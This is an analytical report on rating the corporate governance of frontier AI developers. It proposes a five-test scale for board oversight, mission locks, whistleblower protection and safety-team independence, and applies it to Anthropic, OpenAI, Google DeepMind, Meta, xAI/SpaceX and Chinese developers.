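For a mission lock, the scorer needs to find out who can change the company's purpose, what obstacles or penalties they would face, and who could enforce the purpose if managers ignored it. The obstacles and penalties may include the need for a large majority of votes, a long delay, public embarrassment or the loss of a licence. xAI faced almost none when it gave up its benefit status. A foundation that holds most of the votes could make a change much harder, as could a charter clause that requires the approval of nine-tenths of shareholders to amend, and neither depends on American law.

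Whoever can enforce the company's purpose also needs a reason to do so. If only shareholders can sue, and they would profit from abandoning the purpose, their right to sue offers little protection.

The purpose in a charter is often too general to settle whether a company may release a particular model. The commitments that bear on releases are usually in the safety framework, which managers can rewrite. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did not have to change its legal purpose to do this. The scorer should therefore apply the question to whichever document contains the relevant commitment, even if it is only a policy on the company's website.

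### Whistleblower protection

This item covers whether an insider can reach someone with the power to act, and whether they have a remedy if the company then punishes them. A company can set up the reporting channel itself, but it cannot credibly provide the whole remedy, because a dismissed worker needs someone other than the employer to decide the case.

Two international standards deal mainly with the reporting channel. ISO 37002, published in 2021, gives guidance to organisations of any size or type. It is based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection, and covers four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and closing the case. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, updated its own whistleblowing guidelines in 2022. Neither document gives workers rights that a court would enforce. Under the G20/OECD Principles, workers should be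 able to take concerns about illegal or unethical practices to the board or to public authorities without losing their rights.

The institute's 29 sub-items draw on the ISO and ICC standards, but some still specify a mechanism rather than the function it serves. One gives points for a reporting channel run by an outside contractor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 10 out of 10 on it and Google scored zero, although a public authority or a staff representative could also receive reports without involving managers. Another sub-item is closer to the function, giving points for an impartial person or department that handles reports, preferably one attached to the board. Google scored highest on it with 8, while Anthropic scored 5 and OpenAI and Meta 3 each. No company earned a point for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for measuring whether its system works.

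A scorer who looks at function will also notice who receives the reports. Under the protocol Meta is developing, they go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Because the Chief AI Officer approves releases, an engineer who believes a release broke the rules would be complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 handles this better. Staff can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer go to a board member. The institute nevertheless gave Anthropic zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's own summary of the policy.

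A scorer assessing the remedy should look for access to an independent decision-maker and should not require that the worker won. A sales employee at Google in Britain told an employment tribunal that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's behaviour. The judge dismissed all three of her claims, but she still had the protection this item covers, a hearing before someone Google did not employ.

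### Safety-team independence

Here the question is who hires, funds and can dismiss the safety team, and whether managers can override it.

The EU Code covers most of this. Under Measure 8.2, people with responsibility for risk should have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A safety team needs computing power because it cannot test a model properly without running it at scale. The examples of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3 include structural independence for those who assess risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation.

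Developers without a published safety framework have accepted similar duties in general terms. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed a Chinese set of commitments, last updated in July 2025, under which companies designate a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. Mistral signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which include assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Signing does not show that a company has done any of this, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as generic. But the commitments do show that asking a Chinese or French company about its safety team does not apply a purely American expectation.

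The answers may still lack detail. Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center has more than ten full-time technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. This answer shows that a team exists but not who can close it.

### Five tests and a scale

The four questions are similar enough that a scorer can judge any proposed equivalent with the same five tests. Information and independence come fairly directly from the G20/OECD Principles. Authority follows from Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, which makes go/no-go decisions depend on whether the risk is acceptable, because that rule has little effect unless somebody has the power to refuse. Enforceability reflects the Code's use of auditors and the Principles' coverage of public authorities. Visibility to outsiders matters because a rater cannot inspect the company, and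 Measure 8.3 also suggests publishing the whistleblower policy.

The table gives a wording for each level. "It" means whatever does the job, such as a committee, an officer, a regulator, or the person who receives a whistleblower's report. For mission lock, "release" means "change of purpose".

| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | It learns of risks after the release, or never | It sees what managers choose to send | It receives set reports before every major release | It can also seek further tests, or hears directly from staff | Outside experts also check what it hears |
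| Independence | The people who want the release judge its risks | Separate people judge the risks, but answer to managers who build or sell the model | It has its own route to the board or a regulator, though managers can still dismiss it | Managers cannot dismiss it without the consent of a body outside management | Its members also gain nothing from the release |
| Authority | It has no say | It gives advice that managers may reject | Its approval is a required step, but the chief executive has the last word | It can stop a release unless a body outside management overrules it | It can stop a release, and nobody who gains can overrule it |
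| Enforceability | It rests on custom or a spoken promise | It rests on a written policy that no outsider can enforce | An outsider can penalise a breach, but the company can rewrite the rule | An outsider can enforce the rule, and the company cannot drop it alone | An outsider has also enforced it in practice |
| Visibility to outsiders | The company publishes nothing | The company states that it exists | The company publishes its powers | The company also publishes its decisions | Outsiders with access confirm the account |

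To earn a level, an arrangement must also meet the levels below it. The item's score is the average of its scores on the five tests, but it cannot exceed 1 if information, independence or authority scores 0. A committee with wide legal powers and a detailed public charter cannot act on risks it never hears about, and a plain average would let the charter's score offset that lack of information.

A score of 0 means there is evidence that something is missing. If there is no evidence either way, the cell should stay blank at this stage, so that readers can tell a known defect from missing evidence.

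Visibility is the most debatable of the five tests, because an arrangement can work well in secret. For example, a company's board might have quietly blocked several dangerous releases. Such a company would lose some credit under this test, but at most a fifth of the item. That seems fair, because staff and managers are more likely to follow a rule that outsiders know about, and outsiders need something to check before they can accept a claim of equivalence.

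The scale is coarse, and two careful scorers will sometimes differ by a point. But they can find the cell where they disagree, which they couldn't do if each had given the whole domain a single letter grade.

The tests apply equally to foreign arrangements and to the American legal devices that the items name, so public benefit status should not receive full marks automatically. It would score at most 2 on enforceability, because a company's shareholders can vote to give it up.

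### Why limiting managers is not enough

A bank may have the right to block new spending, a venture investor may be able to replace the chief executive, and a regulator may have to approve a product for reasons unrelated to its danger. All of these checks on managers could score well on information, independence and authority without making a catastrophe less likely, and some would make it more likely. For example, an investor who can dismiss a chief executive for missing a launch date is independent of management and has real authority, but uses it to speed up the release.

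Before applying the tests, the scorer has to establish that the arrangement serves safety, meaning that it addresses the kinds of harm the rating covers. Either a written mandate that covers those harms or a record of acting on them is enough to show this. An arrangement with neither earns no credit on the item, though the scorer can describe it in the notes. One that covers only some of the harms earns credit only for those.

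For example, Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers to remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. This binds managers more tightly than most voluntary frameworks, and an outside body enforces it. But the institute observes that the rule is not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events. It should therefore count towards a company's score for handling unlawful content, but not for oversight of risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, unless the authorities have applied it to those risks.

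American structures need the same check. xAI's former public benefit purpose was so broad that a company could claim to serve it by releasing a powerful model quickly and cheaply. Anthropic's stated purpose mentions responsible development, so its trust's mandate at least points towards safety.

A general safeguard can earn credit for a record of action even without a written mandate, because such safeguards often turn out to be useful in ways that nobody planned. For example, an audit committee that exists to prevent fraud may discover that staff falsified a safety test. Crediting that possibility in advance would go too far, because almost every company has an audit committee and would therefore pass.

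### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Safety-team independence is the easiest of the four items to work through because two companies have published their rules and one of them has recently reorganised. Under Anthropic's policy of 29 April 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, is responsible for carrying out the policy and ensuring it has enough resources. The officer approves training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, proposes policy changes, interprets the policy in unclear cases and receives reports of staff violations.

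This scores a 3 on information because the officer works from risk assessments and also hears directly from staff. It does not yet score a 4 because the institute's reviewers found no independent audit of Anthropic's safety evaluations, though the company has promised outside review of its risk reports.

Independence is harder to judge. The reports sent to the board and the trust after each decision must include internal feedback. This gives the officer a regular way to reach both without going through the chief executive, which supports a score of 2. A score of 3 would require a rule that managers cannot dismiss the officer without outside consent, and no such rule appears in the institute's account of the policy. A scorer would also want to know whether the officer owns shares in the company or has another job there, especially in research or product development.

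On authority, the policy requires the officer's approval but leaves the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive. If both must agree, the officer has a veto over the chief executive and might deserve a 3. If the chief executive can proceed alone, the score is 2. The word "ultimate" favours the second reading, so a scorer should give a 2 until Anthropic clarifies the point.

About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. California can also fine the company for violating its own framework, but Anthropic can amend the framework whenever it likes, so enforceability gets a 2. Visibility gets a 3 because the company has promised to publish risk reports every three to six months.

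### OpenAI's advisory group and the 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, gives the main role to its Safety Advisory Group. Before a release, the group receives a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and, where needed, another on the safeguards. It can also recommend deeper testing and seek independent expert opinion, so it scores 3 on information. It scores 1 on authority because OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board-level committee can reverse the leadership's decision, but that power should be scored only under board oversight to avoid counting it twice.

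Much of the group's evidence comes from OpenAI's safety teams, whose place in the company changed in July 2026. Wired reported on 10 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation that put safety and research under a single leader. According to The Next Web, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

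Chen defended the change in a statement to Wired, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He said it was important that safety work be "integrated with frontier-model development", with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. These accounts all rest on Wired's reporting, but Chen spoke on the record and did not dispute the move.

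Events in August are less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and had moved senior members to other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since coming from Anthropic in February, now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. In both accounts, senior staff continue the work in several risk areas, but the only source for the reporting line to Jain is OpenAI's statement.

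OpenAI has made similar changes before. In 2024 the leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, resigned, and the company moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information at the time that the new structure appeared to put more power directly under chief executive Sam Altman. Later that year OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the Preparedness team, to another research role, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Gizmodo reports that the company disbanded a Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and that its former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke.

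Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Departures alone are weak evidence, because people leave for many reasons and OpenAI was also losing executives who did not work on safety. Jan Leike, a former leader of the superalignment team, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", but he went on to work for Anthropic, a competitor. The reassignments and mergers are stronger evidence for this item. They show that management can move the head of a safety team or dissolve the team, and these reports give no sign that it needed anyone else's consent.

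OpenAI therefore gets a 1 for independence. Different people assess and build the models, but the assessors answer to an executive who is responsible for both. The score might have been 2 before July if Heidecke had his own route to the board, but this is unclear from press accounts. Enforceability is 2, for the same reasons as at Anthropic. Visibility is 3 because OpenAI has published the group's conclusions for major models, including its finding that one version of GPT-5 needed the safeguards for "High" capability.

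| Test | Anthropic, policy of April 2026 | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and reporting lines of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 3 | 3 |
| Independence | 2 | 1 |
| Authority | 2 | 1 |
| Enforceability | 2 | 2 |
| Visibility to outsiders | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The 0.4 gap comes from two one-point judgements, and a more generous reading of either company's documents would change it. The individual rows are more useful than the averages because they show that both companies inform their safety staff fairly well and publish a good deal, but neither protects those staff from their own managers.

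Chen's argument deserves more weight than the table gives it. A team that joins a project early can change how engineers train a model, while a separate team may see the model only once the launch date is fixed and objections are harder to act on. The scale gives little credit for this informal influence because outsiders can rarely observe it. If OpenAI published examples of safety staff changing or delaying a launch after July 2026, a scorer would have a reason to think the merger had helped. Without such examples, the scorer knows only that the safety teams now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research.

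The two aims need not conflict. Banks also place risk staff close to the business, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advises that dismissing a bank's chief risk officer require board approval and be disclosed publicly. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its head of safety while leaving the team inside the research division. In France or China, a different body could approve the dismissal, provided it was outside management and its mandate included safety.

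## Deciding which company to score when the developer belongs to a group

Whether a body counts as "outside management" depends on which company is being scored. A committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, looks like an outside check if Google DeepMind is scored on its own, but it is part of the business that sells the model if the whole group is scored. Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index raise this problem. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are units of listed groups, Meta builds its models in a division that is not a separate company, and xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

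The Future of Life Institute's index mixes parent companies and subsidiaries. It grades "Google DeepMind", but its table of whistleblowing scores has a column for "Google", and its evidence on Alibaba Cloud's policy is a code of ethics for the entire Alibaba Group. Mixing levels can be right if the scorer does it deliberately and applies the same rule to every group.

### Scoring the level where a refusal stands

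For most questions about power, the best level to score is the stopping level, the lowest level at which somebody can refuse a release and nobody higher up can reverse the refusal. Scoring only the unit that builds the models keeps attention on the people who make the daily decisions, but the unit may have no directors, shareholders or legal existence. Scoring only the parent avoids that problem, but a group with a hundred thousand employees has many policies that have little to do with AI.

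Company law is often a reason to score the parent rather than the subsidiary. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares elects its directors. They may refuse an instruction, but the parent can replace them with others who will follow it. A subsidiary's veto therefore counts as its own only if the parent has given up the power to override it, in a charter, a contract or a public rule that the parent cannot quietly change. Otherwise, the scorer should rate the parent and treat the subsidiary's committees as the parent's internal safeguards.

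This doesn't settle every item, because a safety team works in a particular place and a whistleblower has a particular employer.

| Item | Level to score | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | The stopping level | Safety framework, annual report, board committee charters |
| Mission lock | Whoever can rewrite the purpose or the safety commitments | Charter, company register, the framework's rules on amendment |
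| Safety-team independence | The team, and the managers above it up to the first body outside management | Safety framework, announcements of reorganisations |
| Whistleblower protection | The employer and whoever receives reports, with a separate entry for each country where many AI staff work | Code of conduct, employment contracts, local law |

To find the stopping level, the scorer can trace one release upwards:

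1. Pick a recent model and note which legal entity offers it. The terms of service usually name one.
2. Find the person or body in the safety framework whose approval the release needs.
3. Find out who can appoint, dismiss and overrule that person. Listed American companies publish a proxy statement before the annual shareholders' meeting, with the directors, the board committees and the largest holders of votes. Foreign companies with shares in New York give similar details in an annual report on Form 20-F. For British subsidiaries, the public register at Companies House shows the directors and the controlling owner.
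4. Continue until nobody above has the power to overrule. This is usually the parent's board, and behind it whoever holds most of the votes.
5. Read the code of conduct separately, noting which staff it covers, what they can report and who receives the report.
6. Look for an occasion when the company delayed or cancelled a release, and find out who decided. A real decision is better evidence than an organisation chart.

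If the second or third step gives no answer, the scorer should provisionally rate the parent and record the gap. The search is easy for some groups. The South Korean company Naver develops its HyperCLOVA X models through a subsidiary, Naver Cloud, but the parent's board makes the final decision, so Stelling and her co-authors could credit that arrangement without working out who runs the cloud business.

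### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a London startup, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain research group in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. If DeepMind had gained that structure, a scorer might have had good reason to rate it on its own.

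DeepMind answers to Google's management, which answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each. Together they control just over half the votes and can elect the directors. Alphabet's board has an audit and compliance committee, but DeepMind's framework names no board-level risk or audit committee. This helps explain why the institute could not tell which body can halt a release against the executives' wishes.

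Google has also shown that it controls the unit's commitments. NDTV's *AI engineer says Google fired him after protest over Israel deals* reports that in 2025 Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind staff objected, but the change stood. The unit's leader, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in frontier development, but the institute's reviewers noticed a gap between his public messages and Google's political conduct. A scorer who credits the unit with Hassabis's views may be crediting a position that Google does not share.

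Scoring a unit for powers it lacks can change a result considerably. If Google DeepMind is treated as a complete company and Alphabet as an outsider, the body that approves releases could earn a 3 on the five-test scale for both independence and authority, because only the outside owner could remove its members or overrule it. At group level, it gets a 1 for independence, because its members answer to managers who sell the model. It gets a 2 for authority, because its approval is required but nothing public prevents Google's chief executive from having the last word. The mistake adds three points across the five tests, which raises the item's average by 0.6. That is more than the 0.4 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on safety-team independence.

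### Meta and Alibaba Cloud

The choice is simpler at Meta because its AI division has no directors of its own. Meta's survey response listed a team for preparedness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, as well as an AI security team. The Chief AI Officer approves releases and works under Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he is the level at which the scorer stops.

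Founder control may sometimes help safety. Shareholders who dislike a delayed release cannot dismiss Zuckerberg, so he is freer than most chief executives to accept one. But this helps only as long as he wants the delay, and a scorer is rating the arrangement rather than his current opinions. Meta could raise its score without changing its share structure by publishing a rule that the independent directors must decide on any release the safety team objects to, and that their decision will be made public.

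Choosing which company to score is harder for Alibaba Cloud. The institute credits Alibaba with a two-layer safety strategy, with one layer in the Qwen team, which develops the models, and the other in the group's security team. This shows that people at both levels work on safety, but not who can refuse a release. The group's parent is a Cayman Islands company, and the Alibaba Partnership, made up mostly of senior managers, has the right to nominate a majority of the parent's directors. Those directors would find it hard to act as an outside check on the same managers, however much influence the party organisation and any state shareholders have.

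A scorer who cannot find a published rule for Qwen releases should rate Alibaba Group on board oversight and leave authority blank until the company explains who decides on releases. In 2023 Alibaba announced that it would separate its cloud business from the group, then abandoned the plan. The separation would have required the scorer to examine a new board, so scorers should check the choice of entity for each edition.

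### xAI after the sale to SpaceX

xAI's legal form has changed several times since it gave up benefit corporation status in 2024. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) described a two-step merger that left xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary and protected SpaceX from its legal liabilities. Nevada records listed SpaceX as "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026). The term belongs to limited liability companies, whose owners can run them without a board of directors, so there may have been no board below SpaceX's to score.

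On 6 May Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The business adopted the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* reported that the legal entity had ceased to exist, but neither the announced plan nor the new name proves this. A scorer should look for a dissolution or merger filing in Nevada and for xAI's name in the list of subsidiaries that SpaceX files with American regulators.

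Either way, the stopping level is SpaceX, a Texas corporation. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) calls Texas's recent company statutes corporate-friendly. They let companies make it harder for small shareholders to sue or put proposals to a vote, which weakens one possible means of enforcing any safety commitment. Public shareholders also have limited voting power. The Next Web (2026) reported that SpaceX's two-class share structure was more extreme than is typical of American technology companies. According to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company had about 8.2 billion Class A and 5.3 billion Class B shares in October. Class B therefore made up 39% of the shares, and would hold 87% of the votes if each Class B share carried ten, as at Alphabet and Meta. The scorer would need to find out who owns the Class B shares and how many votes each one carries.

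The stock market listing in June has already made some difference. SpaceX bought xAI without consulting all investors in both companies and without an investment bank's opinion on whether the price was fair, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). When SpaceX later considered merging with Tesla, another company Musk runs, both boards formed committees of independent directors at shareholders' request. Musk said his conflicts of interest barred him from their discussions, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*.

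These committees show that SpaceX can remove a decision from Musk's control, but they earn no credit for safety because their task is to judge a merger. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's August 2025 risk management framework, which predates the sale. A SpaceX committee with similar independence and a mandate to review model releases would fill that gap. It would face strong commercial pressure because AI is now the group's largest source of revenue, bringing in $7.56 billion of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

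### How much credit an inherited policy deserves

AI units within a group often rely on the parent's code of conduct or reporting policy. A large parent can pay for a hotline, trained investigators and lawyers that a small laboratory would struggle to afford, and its investigators may be further removed from the managers whom staff are complaining about. But those investigators may know little about AI, and a general code may not cover the danger an engineer wants to report.

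The institute's whistleblowing scores allow a rough estimate of how much the second problem matters. The institute's overall average gives equal weight to five groups of sub-items, one of which covers AI. The last column below shows what each company would score if its policy had no AI provisions.

| Developer | Evidence behind the score | Published average (out of 10) | Average without AI provisions |
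|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's survey answers | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Meta | Group harassment policy and survey answers | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| xAI | Survey answers from the Winter 2025 edition, before the sale | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Group code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Provisions on AI account for about a third of Google's score and about a third of Meta's. Google's points for these provisions depend heavily on the company's own description of its policies, because its code of conduct is public but its full reporting policy is not. For 2026, Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year and linked to the code, which covers both employees and the extended workforce.

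Alibaba's code covers breaches of the law, of the code and of related group policies. It might not protect an engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous. Where the law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, as in California, a policy that covers breaches of law also covers breaches of the framework. The same group policy can therefore be adequate for staff in San Francisco but not for colleagues elsewhere.

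The scorer also needs the parent's current policy. The institute relied on a copy of Alibaba's code filed with American regulators in 2014, years before the first Qwen model. Ranking Digital Rights, in its 2025 edition, found a confidential reporting channel at Alibaba Group, so the score of 0.5 may understate the reporting channels open to the cloud unit's staff.

A policy inherited from the parent company should get full credit if it applies to the unit's staff, covers the kinds of harm in the rating, and sends reports to someone who can act on a release. If it covers only some of those harms, the scorer should credit it only for those. If reports go to people with no influence over the unit, the authority score should be lower. The scorer should apply the same tests to a policy the unit wrote itself, because the unit's own managers may be worse placed to receive a complaint than the parent's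 lawyers.

It is also easy to credit one policy twice by mistake. The index lists Meta's planned channel for reporting catastrophic risk under safety culture, in the Safety Frameworks domain, and again under governance. Suppose a reviewer raises Meta's grade by a third of a letter, or 0.3, in both domains because of this channel. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, so the channel adds 0.1 to that reviewer's result instead of 0.05. Small differences can matter, since only 0.01 separated Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud in the Summer 2026 edition.

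A scheme also counts the same policy twice when it awards marks for a group policy and further marks for a unit policy that only points to the group's. To prevent this, the scorer can list the documents and write beside each one the item where it earns credit. A document can count under two items only if it establishes a different fact for each.

### British law and Google's staff in London

The law that protects a whistleblower depends mainly on where the person works, so one group policy may operate alongside several national laws. The index lists no British provisions beside its whistleblowing indicators, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In its survey, the institute asks companies with regional policies to answer for the one that covers most of their frontier AI managers, researchers and engineers. A company could follow that instruction and still leave out a large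 office abroad.

Britain's main whistleblower statute, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, added protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. It generally covers people who ordinarily work in Great Britain, including agency staff and many contractors, wherever the parent company is incorporated. To be protected, workers must reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, environmental damage, or the concealment of any of these. The wrongdoing can take place in another country.

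Workers can report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list, but the conditions for going to the press are stricter. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the report was the main reason for it, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply. A contract term is void to the extent that it prevents a protected report.

The British statute is broader than California's AI act. A Google salesperson in London who learned that a model was endangering users could rely on it without working on safety or showing any risk of catastrophe. But the danger must have occurred, be occurring or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean at least probable. An engineer who reports a 2% chance that a model will help someone build a weapon might therefore fail, and would have a stronger claim if they reported a breach of a specific legal duty.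 The British statute also does not generally require employers to set up a reporting channel, so Google's London staff rely on company policy for a channel and on British law for a remedy.

A judge dismissed the three claims brought by Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee. According to HR Grapevine's *Google employee loses tribunal after alleging retaliation for reporting sexual comments* (2026), the tribunal accepted that her complaint about a colleague's behaviour was a protected disclosure but found no link between it and her later treatment. A scorer can take the ruling as evidence that the law reaches Google's staff, but not that Google retaliated against her.

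The other claim comes from an AI engineer who distributed flyers in DeepMind's London office and emailed colleagues to protest against military work for Israel. Google dismissed the engineer in September 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. The engineer alleges unfair dismissal, discrimination based on belief and whistleblowing detriment (punishment for making a report).

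Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), which presents the engineer's side, makes the legal argument that the engineer was warning that Google was failing in its obligation under international law to prevent genocide. Google disputes the account and denies that it dismissed the engineer for expressing opinions. The tribunal had not ruled when Foxglove published its account in May 2026. The whistleblowing part of the claim may depend on whether the flyers and emails conveyed information about a legal breach or only an opinion, and on whether they were the reason for the dismissal. Until a tribunal decides, a scorer should record the claim as an unresolved allegation.

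The institute lists both claims under Google DeepMind, along with a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director in Florida. Only the engineer's claim concerns DeepMind. If DeepMind gets credit for Google's reporting policy, complaints that Google handled under that policy are fair evidence of how well it works. They are much weaker evidence of whether DeepMind's researchers feel able to raise safety concerns, so the scorer should treat the two questions separately.

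In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, because they wanted the American and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). A recognised union could advise and represent a whistleblower without answering to Google, so it should count towards whistleblower protection once recognition takes effect. It should not count towards board oversight, because it would normally bargain over pay, hours and holidays and could not stop a release.

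## Party committees, state investors and boards in Chinese developers

A scorer has to decide which item each supervisory body at a Chinese developer counts towards, as with a union at Google. These bodies can include a board, a supervisory board or audit committee, a party organisation, a state investor and an ethics review committee, each with different powers.

### The organs of a Chinese company

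China's legislature revised the Company Law in December 2023, and the revision took effect on 1 July 2024. As in an American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, whom Chinese law calls the general manager. The shareholders' meeting can also amend the articles of association, which serve the same purpose as an American charter, with two-thirds of the votes.

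Traditionally a Chinese company also has a supervisory board alongside its board of directors. Employees make up at least a third of the supervisors. Supervisors can inspect the accounts, require directors and managers to correct conduct that harms the company, propose their dismissal and sue them. They cannot dismiss directors or managers or veto business decisions.

The revised law allows a company to replace its supervisory board with an audit committee of directors that takes over its powers. In a joint-stock company, the form that listed companies take, more than half of the committee's members must hold no other post in the company and have no tie that could affect their judgement. A company with 300 or more staff that gives up its supervisory board must put an employee representative on the board of directors.

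Neither organ has a safety mandate, so under the rule for general safeguards neither earns credit on board oversight until it has acted on a safety matter. That could happen more easily than their formal duties suggest, because Chinese law requires developers to carry out certain reviews before they offer a model to the public. An audit committee with the supervisors' powers can require managers to correct a breach of the law, and a record of one such intervention would be good evidence of board oversight.

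### Party organisations in state-owned and private firms

Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for a party organisation, and the Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more party members work. A rater who finds a party branch at a developer with several hundred staff therefore learns almost nothing about how the developer makes decisions. Whether the state controls the company matters much more.

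In a company that the state wholly owns or controls, Article 170 gives the party organisation a leading role and has it discuss major business matters. Party rules require this discussion to take place before the board or the managers decide. The party secretary is usually also the chairman, and other members of the party committee sit on the board. The board still votes, but its chairman has usually already taken a position in the party committee. A scorer tracing who decided on a model release should therefore look at the party committee as well as the board. None of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index is state-controlled, but China Telecom, a central state-owned group, trains its own language models, and a wider index would have to cover it.

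Article 170 does not apply where the state holds only a minority stake. In private companies, the party's constitution gives the party organisation softer tasks, such as promoting party policy, encouraging the company to obey the law and leading the trade union, but no right to consider decisions first. Its actual influence varies with the founder, the company's dependence on official goodwill and the identity of the party secretary. If the secretary is a company executive, the organisation may add no independent voice.

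From 2015 the party pressed state-owned firms to write its role into their articles of association. For *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt collected the amendments that companies listed on the mainland adopted up to 2018. About 90% of the state-owned firms had amended their articles, against about 6% of the private firms, which were not required to. Politically connected private firms were more likely to amend theirs than other private firms. The amendments ranged from symbolic recognition of the party to a role for its committee in decisions and senior appointments.

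Party clauses in companies' articles of association vary in strength. The first article of ZCZL's *Articles of Association* (2025) cites the party's constitution and gives the party organisation a core leadership and political role in the company, an industrial group in Zhengzhou. Article 13 of a Shenzhen-listed company's *Articles of Association* (2026) provides, in a single sentence, only that the company sets up a party organisation and carries out party activities. The securities regulator's model articles for listed companies contain almost the same sentence, so a scorer should read it as compliance with a template. Wording like ZCZL's is more informative, especially in a private firm, because few private firms in Lin and Milhaupt's sample had adopted provisions that strong.

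Articles of association show what a company's rules provide, not how anyone applies them. A party secretary may be influential even if no clause gives him a role, and a committee with broad powers on paper may meet only for study sessions. Lin and Milhaupt counted clauses, a method that cannot distinguish these cases.

### Golden shares and government funds

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. Chinese authorities have used golden shares mainly in companies that run news and video platforms. In April 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 an entity under the state's internet investment fund took about 1% of a subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business and named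 a director.

According to press accounts, the state's director at the ByteDance unit has a say over content and some senior appointments. ByteDance says the stake meets a Chinese licensing requirement and does not affect its operations elsewhere. A scorer cannot settle this from the size of the stake. The other two directors can outvote the state's director unless the subsidiary's articles provide a veto, so a scorer would need to see the articles.

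The Alibaba stake shows why the choice of entity matters. It gives the state a director in a media subsidiary, but the Qwen models should be scored at the level of Alibaba Group. The media seat does not let its holder block a Qwen release. Crediting Alibaba Cloud with state oversight because "the government has a golden share in Alibaba" would assign the state's power to the wrong company.

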